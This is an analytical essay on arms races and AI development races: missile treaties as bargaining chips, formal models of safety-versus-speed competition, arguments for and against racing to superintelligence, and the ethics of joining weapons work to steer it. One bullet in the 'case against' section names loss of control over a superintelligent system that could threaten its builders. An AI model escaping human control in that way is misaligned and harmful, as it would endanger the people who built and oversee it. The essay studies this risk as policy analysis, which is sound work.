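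The cruise missile became even harder to trade after President Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, because the air-launched version became the main way to keep older bombers useful and offset the Soviet lead in large land-based missiles. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 set no limit on the range of air-launched cruise missiles. It counted aircraft armed with them towards a ceiling, but the first 120 aircraft would not displace any missiles. A protocol restricted the ground- and sea-launched versions to 600 kilometres, but only until the end of 1981. The United States planned to build 3,400 air-launched cruise missiles by 1986, and the Soviet Union was already testing one of its own.

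The cruise missile did eventually work as a bargaining chip. Under the INF Treaty, the United States destroyed the ground-launched version, one of the two missiles that NATO deployed in 1983. By then the Soviet Union had a similar class of missile to give up, NATO had stated what it wanted in return, and Gorbachev was in power. The United States kept the submarine- and air-launched versions, which had more uses and more supporters.

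The Reagan administration also defended the MX, a large land-based missile, as a bargaining chip. Woolf found no evidence that the administration ever planned to cancel it, and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 didn't restrain the programme. Cooper counters that the United States built fewer MX missiles than it had planned and cancelled the version that would have moved by rail. But the Cold War was ending, which was reason enough to buy fewer missiles.

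### Did the states have to join?

Treaties limit the weapons of states that have them, so the states that sign are usually the ones in the race. That alone doesn't show that they had to join the race to limit it. The Red Cross had no lasers to trade when it campaigned for a ban on blinding lasers, and states adopted the ban.

A state may also be able to bargain with its ability to build weapons. The members of Congress who wanted only research on missile defence believed this in 1970, but nobody tested their view. NATO's plan to deploy American missiles in Europe is mixed evidence. The Soviet Union began negotiating in 1981, two years before the first missiles arrived, but it made no acceptable offer while it still hoped that European protesters would stop the deployment.

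Hayes suggested a different method in 1974. He wanted the United States to announce gradual cuts to forces it could spare, such as nuclear weapons or troops in Europe, and publicly challenge the Warsaw Pact to match them. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 worked in much this way. President Bush needed weapons to withdraw, but he used old ones and didn't have to build any for the purpose.

Building in order to bargain is therefore most defensible when a rival already has a weapon and the builder has nothing similar to give up and has said in advance what it would accept in return. The missiles in Europe met these conditions better than the cruise missile of 1972. In 1972 the United States had no agreed use for its new weapon, so it had no settled view of what the weapon was worth.

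### What became of the limits

None of these treaties is still in force, and neither is New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

| Treaty | Signed | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | 1936 | Japan gave notice that it would leave |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | 2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
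| INF Treaty | 1987 | 2019 | The United States withdrew after Russian violations |
| New START | 2010 | 2026 | It expired in February without a successor |

In *Nuclear Arms Control Coming Back from Oblivion Again*, Rudesill (2020) describes renewed arms racing after the Trump administration decided in October 2018 to leave the INF Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and stopped allowing inspections, though it claimed to be respecting the treaty's main limits. New START expired in 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

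A treaty that lasts thirty years limits weapons for thirty years, so its eventual end doesn't show that the bargaining chip failed. But ending does reduce the treaty's benefit. In the invented example, suppose the danger is spread evenly over time and a treaty lasts for only half of that time. It then prevents half as much harm, so the programme needs a 42 per cent chance of producing the treaty, instead of 21 per cent, to be better than abstaining.

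The endings also make sense if governments use treaties to compete. *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) drew attention to treaties as a way to strengthen American advantages and offset an enemy's strengths. *Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer, 2022), a history of SALT, argues that American leaders wanted the talks partly to steer the nuclear competition towards areas where the United States was ahead. A government that signs for this reason will want to leave once the treaty restricts something it has become better at. The United States accepted limits on missile defence when its own system was doubtful and the Soviet Union was strong. By 2002 American technology had improved, and Russia was too weak to offer much for keeping the treaty.

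Trading away a weapon also gives up the leverage it provided. After the INF Treaty, the United States had no ground-launched missiles of the banned ranges. When Russia violated the treaty, the United States could threaten to build new ones but had none to offer to remove.

Cooper thinks the United States should now build up its arsenal to have something to bargain with. In early 2025 he argued that Russia and China had little reason to negotiate while they were expanding their arsenals and the United States was not. He recommended deploying 25 to 50 more warheads when New START expired and continuing work on a new sea-launched cruise missile. He also proposed a treaty that would give all three countries equal limits.

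A third country makes such a trade harder. Weapons that the United States builds to bargain with Russia may also give China a reason to build more. Under equal limits, any two of the countries acting together would have twice as many weapons as the third, and Cooper himself worries that Russia and China might act together. The three countries cannot solve this by each demanding as many weapons as the other two combined, because if the United States and Russia both had that many, China would have none.

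## Races in which speed costs safety

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller in the United States and Werner Heisenberg in Germany both worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, Teller privately urged the American government to delay the bomb to allow more calculations and tests. The calculations were reassuring, but if the fear had been justified, getting the bomb before Germany would not have saved anyone.

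A shared-risk technology is one whose failure can harm everyone. Winning a race to develop one protects the winner from the rival but not from such a failure, and hurrying may make failure more likely.

If racing makes a disaster more likely, joining can do more harm than abstaining even when the rival is certain to build. In an invented example, a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a rival's monopoly without a disaster would do 100. A rival with no competitor can take its time and has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so the expected harm of abstaining is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 100 = 145. If we join, the harm without a disaster falls to 40, but haste raises the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. The expected harm of joining is then 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 40 = 232. With these figures, joining reduces harm only if the chance of disaster in a race is below about 11 per cent.

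The argument for joining then depends on how much our taking part raises the chance of disaster. Economists and philosophers have built several models of this. The models show which assumptions lead to a more dangerous race, but not how dangerous AI is.

### How much safety a lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

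Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. Armstrong and colleagues give the result without the algebra, which takes only three steps.

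1. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, so its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
2. To overtake, the follower has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *D*. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means if *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader can sustain a safety level of at most *D*/*e*, or complete safety if *D* is at least *e*. With *e* at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows a safety level of 0.8. If a new team enters 0.1 behind the leader, the leader can sustain a level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

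The leader's wish to be careful doesn't change this limit, because a leader who exceeds it gives the follower a reason to cut corners and overtake. But the limit depends heavily on how much the follower minds losing. If the follower hardly minds, with an *e* of 0.1, a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety. People who join a race because they think a rival's victory would be terrible have a high *e*, so they are the entrants most likely to make the leader hurry.

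Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average chance of disaster when each team's capability is random. The next table shows the results of their formulas for capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, on a scale where complete safety sets a team back by 1.

| | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
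| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and with how much they mind losing. It usually also rises with how much they know, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Public knowledge of capabilities also reduces the danger when winning is less decisive, according to *Information Hazards in AI Races*.

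The model makes several simplifying assumptions. Teams choose their safety level once and can't react to what others do. Whether a disaster happens depends only on the winner's precautions, so a reckless loser does no damage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster affects all the firms equally.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited money, computing power and staff between speed and safety. In the model, spending more on safety makes a disaster less likely but slows a firm down, which lowers its chance of reaching AGI first.

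If more firms divide the same total resources, they spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms still race. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a firm that stays out suffers from a disaster anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

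An invented example shows how this can be rational for each firm. Suppose that AGI has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster whoever builds it, that it is otherwise worth 100 to the winner, and that losing is worth nothing. The table gives our expected payoff for two levels of harm from a disaster.

| | Disaster costs us 300 | Disaster costs us 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **We build AGI first** | −20 | −830 |
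| **A rival builds it first** | −90 | −900 |
| **Nobody builds it** | 0 | 0 |

In the model in Tan's (2026) *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, everyone would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if a rival is about to build it, building it first improves a player's payoff by 70, whether a disaster lowers payoffs by 300 or 3,000. The loss from a disaster is part of the payoff for both winning and losing, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect" and concludes that neither the prospect of a worse catastrophe nor smaller disasters that serve as warnings will slow a race that has already begun.

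This seems to contradict *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, in which a bad enough disaster turns the race into an assurance game. But that essay compares building alone with mutual restraint, while Tan's result depends on the assumption that the race is under way and the opponent will speed up by default. Tan draws the same contrast with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

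The cancellation in the example also depends on the chance of disaster staying at 30 per cent whether or not we join. Suppose joining gives us an even chance of being first but adds to the risk of disaster. If a disaster costs us 300, joining improves our payoff only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to that risk. If a disaster costs 3,000, joining has to add less than about 1 point. The size of the disaster therefore matters if our own speed affects its likelihood, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result about the number of firms suggests it does.

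In their model, if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A firm might also support regulation, because a rule that binds everyone lets it be careful without falling behind. Bueno de Mesquita suggested that this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development.

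A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. It would offer a safer route to AGI and might lead private competitors to be more cautious. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that cautious public entry, consolidation and limits on resources each help only in some environments. For example, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. A government would therefore have to know which kind of market it was entering to judge whether its project would help.

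Tan prefers to change the payoffs directly. Making developers liable for disasters would raise the cost of unsafe deployment, and sharing the winner's gains would give developers less reason to fear losing. The model requires liability of twice one player's loss from the disaster, which no company could pay after an existential catastrophe. Tan accepts this limit but still expects the threat of liability to discourage unsafe deployment.

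### When firms can slow down together

Real companies can watch one another and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that do this continuously. Their research was prompted by Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 to "pace the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

In the model, safety research sets the highest level of AI capability that is safe, and that level rises at a steady speed, *g*, which is lower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm goes beyond the safe level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits by α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers them by a smaller amount, β. Racing means advancing at top speed, and pacing means staying at the safe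 level.

Two thresholds divide the possible levels of danger into three regions. Danger is the effective rate of disaster per unit of time for firms that start at the safe level and race. The example in the table uses values from Fudenberg and Koh's illustration, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5.

| Danger of racing | In the example | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
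| Between the two thresholds | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

Below the lower threshold, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing together, even after allowing for the risk. They gain 1 − *g* of extra speed, and each unit of progress by both firms raises profits by α − β. Between the thresholds, both would earn more by pacing together, but a firm facing a rival that will always race earns more by racing too. It would lose the full α on each unit of capability it gave up if it slowed down alone. Above the upper threshold, the danger is so great that a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

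The middle region resembles the assurance game, where the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh analyze a case in this region where a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety and earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

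Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because racing then gives the firms much less extra speed. But even in the most dangerous region, the leader prefers to keep racing if AI is already far beyond what is safe, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long.

The firms also consider only their own lost profits, so they might not hold back even when the danger is far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about the wider damage.

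Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Companies often have more advanced models than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh consider a version in which a rival sees a firm's progress only after a delay, so the firm can race unnoticed and build a lasting lead before the rival responds. Pacing fails however short the delay in the least dangerous region, and can survive any delay in the most dangerous one. In between, it survives only up to a maximum delay, which gets longer as the danger increases. With the values above and a constant risk beyond the safe level, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6.

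Firms could shorten the delay before rivals detect an acceleration by letting outside evaluators track their internal work. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only change how much risk a team takes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's acceleration by accelerating too, so the prospect of being detected gives each firm a reason not to start. This model seems closer to the situation of AI companies, which do react to one another. Information about capabilities may still do harm if nobody has agreed to slow down.

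### The case for racing to superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an American race in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He predicted that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

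If the winner gained a decisive advantage, falling behind would be much worse than it was in earlier arms races. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, but a state with superintelligence might prevent anyone else from ever catching up. Those who fear this outcome usually add that an authoritarian government could use its victory to dominate the world permanently.

Critics of restraint also point to Chinese investment. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China." The institute cited the head of Alibaba, who had announced plans for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

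Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing but give three further arguments for it. Safe AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it earlier is better. Safety researchers may need more capable models, both to study and to help with their research. And AI might speed up its own development so much that a small lead quickly becomes a huge one.

The argument from safety research supports building advanced models more than it supports hurrying. Researchers can learn more from a new model if they have time to study it before the next one arrives. AI that improves itself would make winning more valuable, but it would also leave less time to notice mistakes.

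### The case against

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts two assumptions that motivate a race to superintelligence and argues that they make the race self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. It identifies three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

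- **War:** A decisive advantage has to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to avoid a nuclear war.
- **Loss of control:** A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it. To give a decisive advantage it would have to improve very quickly, which is when control would be hardest.
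- **Concentration of power:** Whoever controlled such a system would have enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think that American democracy would probably not survive a successful American project.

The argument from war has some gaps. Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival might not attack if it didn't know about the project, didn't understand its importance or thought it could win the race itself. A government might also be unsure whether the project would give its rival a decisive advantage, and a small chance of being dominated may not justify attacking a nuclear power.

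Doubts about the decisive advantage also weaken the case for racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else, because the losers might catch up. A decisive advantage would therefore make Katzke and Futerman's dangers severe, while a smaller one would leave less need to be first. Supporters of racing could argue instead that AI will give a large advantage that lasts for years but isn't enough to defeat a nuclear power. That would make AI more like earlier weapons, and it would justify keeping up with rivals more readily than racing for superintelligence.

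Katzke and Futerman suggest an alternative of this kind, in which the United States could try to keep a general technological lead over China without starting a race to superintelligence. This would be like building a weaker version of an earlier weapon while abstaining from the strongest one.

They also think states could verify an agreement not to build superintelligence, because such a project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy. This seems too optimistic, since companies that sell AI to the public are among those trying to build superintelligence, and the same chips can serve customers or train a more powerful model. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) calls traditional arms control poorly suited to AGI and proposes new arrangements, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military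 from civilian uses.

### How long could a pause last?

A leader that pauses may stay ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because followers learn from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's advances. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer, so it takes 12 months to catch up.

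This weakens the claim that the leader would immediately lose the race if it paused at all, but the leader's extra time is limited. Gan also found that some national rules could make the world less safe while the follower kept racing. For example, a monthly limit on risk lowered the chance that the leader would cause a catastrophe but raised the overall chance of one. The limit slowed the leader late in development, when AI was most capable, and let the follower catch up.

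A pause by both countries avoids that problem, but each has to detect cheating in time to respond. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted could catch up. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to less than 6 months after two years. Both countries would willingly keep to the agreement for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start.

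Gan took several of the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed others, so the dates are illustrative. The more useful result is that an agreement may need better monitoring the longer it lasts. Under the AI Futures Project's plan for a pause from 2035 to 2040, monitoring might have to keep improving for five years.

### If the rival is certain to race

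Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, but allow that it "may be warranted if one's opponent is certain to race." They consider such certainty implausible and think a state can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence. Their argument is therefore strongest while the rival has not decided whether to race, which may still be true of China.

They may concede too much to the advocates of racing. Roussel and colleagues' model includes a threshold above which a state does better to pause even if its rival races. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and that a complete pause carries none. A state with a large lead may still win while taking full precautions, and then nobody causes a disaster. For a state that is behind and has little chance of winning, taking fewer precautions mostly adds danger.

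Uncertainty about the technology also affects whether states race. When the two states in the model can predict who would win, there are sharp boundaries between the conditions in which they race and those in which they pause. Moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational, because neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. The danger is greatest when the states are nearly equal, because a small cut in safety can then change who wins.

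A state whose rival is certain to race therefore still has to ask whether it is far enough ahead to be careful, or so far behind that joining would achieve little. If the two are almost level, each has a stronger reason to race, but a disaster is also more likely. A state might then do more good by defending itself in other ways or slowing the rival down. Those measures also carry risks, since cutting a nuclear power off from a decisive technology could provoke the conflict that Katzke and Futerman fear.

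### When a careful entrant helps

Some people join a race because they expect to be more careful than the others, as Anthropic's founders did. Whether this helps depends partly on where the newcomer ranks. Suppose two teams with capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 are already competing in Armstrong and colleagues' model. All teams know one another's capabilities, and *e* is 0.5. The table below shows how a new team changes the highest level of safety the winner can maintain and still win.

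| New team | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 20% |
| Capability 0.3 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Capability 0.9 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Capability 1.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Capability 1.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| Capability 0.9, bound to a safety level of at least 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Capability 0.9, bound in the same way, and the team at 0.6 drops out | 0.9 | 10% |
| Capability 1.1, bound in the same way | 0.7 | 30% |

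A new team far behind the others makes no difference, and one far ahead can be completely safe and still win. A team that enters slightly ahead of or behind the leader makes the race much more dangerous unless it can make a binding commitment to be careful. Good intentions don't help if the other teams expect it to neglect safety when victory is close.

A binding promise from the newcomer removes most of the danger because the leader no longer fears a reckless sprint. But if the old follower is still in the race, the race is no safer than before the newcomer entered. And if the newcomer is only slightly ahead, keeping its promise can make it lose. In the last row, the old leader overtakes it with a safety level of 0.7, which is lower than if the newcomer had never entered.

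Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about credible caution because the firms in their model slow down when a competitor does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the other teams are as careful as their position allows. Both effects depend on competitors seeing and believing the promise to be cautious. A company that keeps its best models secret, or can drop its commitments when they become a disadvantage, gives competitors little reason to be more cautious.

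The number of competitors also matters. If a careful company attracts new money and researchers to the field, it adds a competitor. If it merges with a rival, or hires people who would otherwise have worked for a less careful company, it may replace a competitor instead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. *IAEA Solution* (2022) examines another way to keep the number down, in which leaders share some discoveries with laggards to give them less reason to join the race.

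But sharing can also help laggards catch up, and a careful leader may help them without meaning to. In Gan's model, the follower's early progress comes mostly from the leader's work. A company that enters a race to lead it carefully can therefore help its rivals advance each time it moves ahead. To keep the lead that allows it to be cautious, it has to gain ground faster than they learn from it.

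## Joining in order to steer from within

Governments decide whether to enter an arms race, but scientists, engineers and companies do the work. Many of them take part because they believe that someone else would do the job if they refused, and would do it less carefully.

### George's job

The best-known example of this reasoning comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, who cannot find work. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that if George refuses, the laboratory will carry on and the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research harder.

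A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will tell George to accept because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Utilitarians, the consequentialists Williams had in mind, would find this answer obvious. According to *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his argument, many people would wonder whether it could be right at all.

Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) calls the doctrine he was attacking "negative responsibility". It makes George as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for his own work. Williams thought that nobody could live by this doctrine and keep their integrity, because it requires George to give up one of his deepest commitments whenever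 someone else's plans mean that doing so would produce the best outcome.

This objection is about whether harm should settle the matter, not whether refusing does less of it. George could agree that his refusal will make chemical weapons arrive sooner and still refuse to make them, though other people would suffer the consequences.

Williams also asked whether a consequentialist could justify refusing by counting remote effects. George might be miserable in the job, but a utilitarian who thinks he should take it has to regard that misery as irrational and give it little weight. His decision might influence other chemists, but few would hear of it, and most would already have made up their minds. This argument against counting influence is much weaker when a famous scientist or a large company refuses in public.

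Glover (1975) examined "if I don't do it, someone else will" alongside other arguments that one person's act makes no difference. He thought most people would be reluctant to take the argument very seriously, but that anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences would find it hard to answer.

Some of these arguments rest on a contribution being too small to notice. Glover answered them with a principle of divisibility, which Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) lists among his main ideas. Under this principle, if a hundred similar acts together cause a harm, each counts as causing a hundredth of it, even if nobody could detect the effect of a single act. For example, if 1,000 engineers each bring a weapon forward by a day, nobody may notice any one engineer's work, but together they bring it forward by almost three years.

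However, the older chemist argues that another chemist would do the work if George refused, not that George's work is too small to matter, so the principle doesn't answer his argument. If equally good substitutes were waiting for all 1,000 engineers, no single refusal would delay the weapon by even a day.

Glover also discussed what he called spirals, in which one person's act affects what others do. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) notes that an act that seems to make no difference can make one through a spiral. A chemist who publicly refuses a job might therefore reduce harm even if the laboratory fills it the next day, because others may then find it easier to refuse.

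### When the substitute is not the same

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a person refused it. It is often partial, because the substitute may start later, be less able or cost more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory would cause 60 units of harm over ten years if George took the job, 100 if his zealous rival took it immediately, and none if the post stayed empty.

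| If George refuses | Harm if he refuses | Harm if he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The rival takes the job at once | 100 | 60 |
| The rival wants more money, so the laboratory cuts other weapons work worth 20 units | 80 | 60 |
| The laboratory takes three of the ten years to fill the post | 70 | 60 |
| The rival has an even chance of taking the job, and nobody else wants it | 50 | 60 |
| A less able chemist takes the job | 45 | 60 |

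Accepting does less harm than refusing in the first three cases and more in the last two. If George's only doubt is whether the rival will take the job, accepting reduces harm only if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to take it.

George should also consider where his zealous rival will go if George takes the job. The rival will still need work, and might fill a post at another weapons laboratory that would otherwise have stayed vacant. If the rival would do 100 units of harm there too, and is more than 40 per cent likely to take that post, George does more harm by accepting his job than by refusing it.

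In a large labour market, one person's refusal to take a job usually reduces total employment by less than one person. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in pay attracts 3 per cent more weapons chemists and leads laboratories to hire 1 per cent fewer. When one chemist refuses, pay rises slightly and draws in replacements until supply and demand match again. Total employment then falls by 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter of a chemist. Where skills are so rare that higher pay attracts almost nobody, it falls by nearly one chemist.

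If a laboratory can easily replace George before he starts, it can probably replace him once it notices he is working slowly or objecting to projects. To steer the research, he has to become hard to replace, which usually means being good at the work. He may then speed up the research more than the zealous rival would have.

### Rotblat, Szilárd and Bethe

Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. In a 1985 memoir he wrote that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". As far as anyone knows, his departure did not delay the bomb. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and others could do his job.

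The army also kept his departure from becoming an example to others. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of their evidence was false, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. They heard only that he was worried about his wife, who was in occupied Poland.

Rotblat later described why others had stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and thought the time to debate its use was after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan. Others feared for their careers. He thought most of his colleagues were content to leave the decision to someone else.

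Leó Szilárd stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory and tried to stop the bomb from being used. In May 1945 he met James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, and failed to persuade him. In July he and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibility. Szilárd sent the petition through official channels, and Truman probably never saw it. Szilárd had also asked Edward Teller to circulate it at Los Alamos, but after speaking to Robert Oppenheimer, Teller did not.

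Szilárd had far more influence in 1939, when he and Einstein helped persuade Roosevelt to act and the government had no programme to protect. By July 1945 the government had spent about $2 billion and had a bomb almost ready. Secrecy also meant he couldn't appeal to Congress or the public. After the war he could, and he and other scientists helped defeat a bill that they thought would leave atomic energy under military control. The Chicago petition is therefore better evidence about protest inside a secret project than about the power of scientists generally.

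Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, turned down Teller's invitation to work on the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and argued publicly against the bomb in 1950. After the Korean War began and Teller and Ulam found a design that would work, he changed his mind and spent several months of 1952 at Los Alamos. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he had hoped to be a force for disarmament there.

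He didn't steer the hydrogen bomb programme towards a weaker weapon. The government tested the large fission bomb he had proposed as a substitute, but tested the hydrogen bomb in the same month. He had more success with disarmament. He advised President Eisenhower's government on how to detect nuclear tests, and in 1958 he took part in the Geneva talks between Western and Soviet scientists that helped lead to the partial test ban of 1963.

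Bethe probably did not need to work on the hydrogen bomb to gain this influence, since he already had a great reputation from the wartime project. Isidor Rabi, who had also opposed the bomb, became one of Eisenhower's main science advisers without helping to design it. Rotblat also had influence from outside. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss arms control, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash.

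Leaving became no easier after the war. Daniel Ellsberg believed that his father, a factory designer, was the only person who had left the hydrogen bomb programme over its purpose, and his father kept that reason secret. In 1954 the government revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, partly because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. This showed other scientists that they could lose their clearances for dissenting.

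### Google and Project Maven

A large company can refuse in public, and it may be harder to replace than one scientist. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used AI to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google's involvement became public in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It also published principles that included a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons.

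The Pentagon continued the project without Google. Palantir, a data company that had long worked for the army and the intelligence agencies, took over much of it. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which had grown from a tool for analysing video into one that helps officers choose targets. The government later raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

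This is close to what the older chemist predicted, that a more enthusiastic substitute would take the refuser's place. Google's withdrawal may still have slowed Maven, because the Pentagon lost access to some of the best AI engineers in the world. Google's promise also covered weapons other than Maven, so the main effect of the refusal may have been on projects that Google never started.

Google's pledge on weapons lasted less than seven years. The company removed it in February 2025, when it was already selling cloud services to the Pentagon again. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that democracies should lead. Google had accepted a version of the argument that its employees rejected in 2018. A company that abstains while its competitors take the contracts gives up the money every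 year, and its managers can reverse the decision at any time.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused only after it had joined, when the US military was already using the company's AI model, Claude, in classified systems. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays a report that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

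Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises an appeals court's opinion. The Department of Defense wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
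|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Dario Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth determines that Claude is a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic products within 180 days |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic |
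| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington rules against it, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

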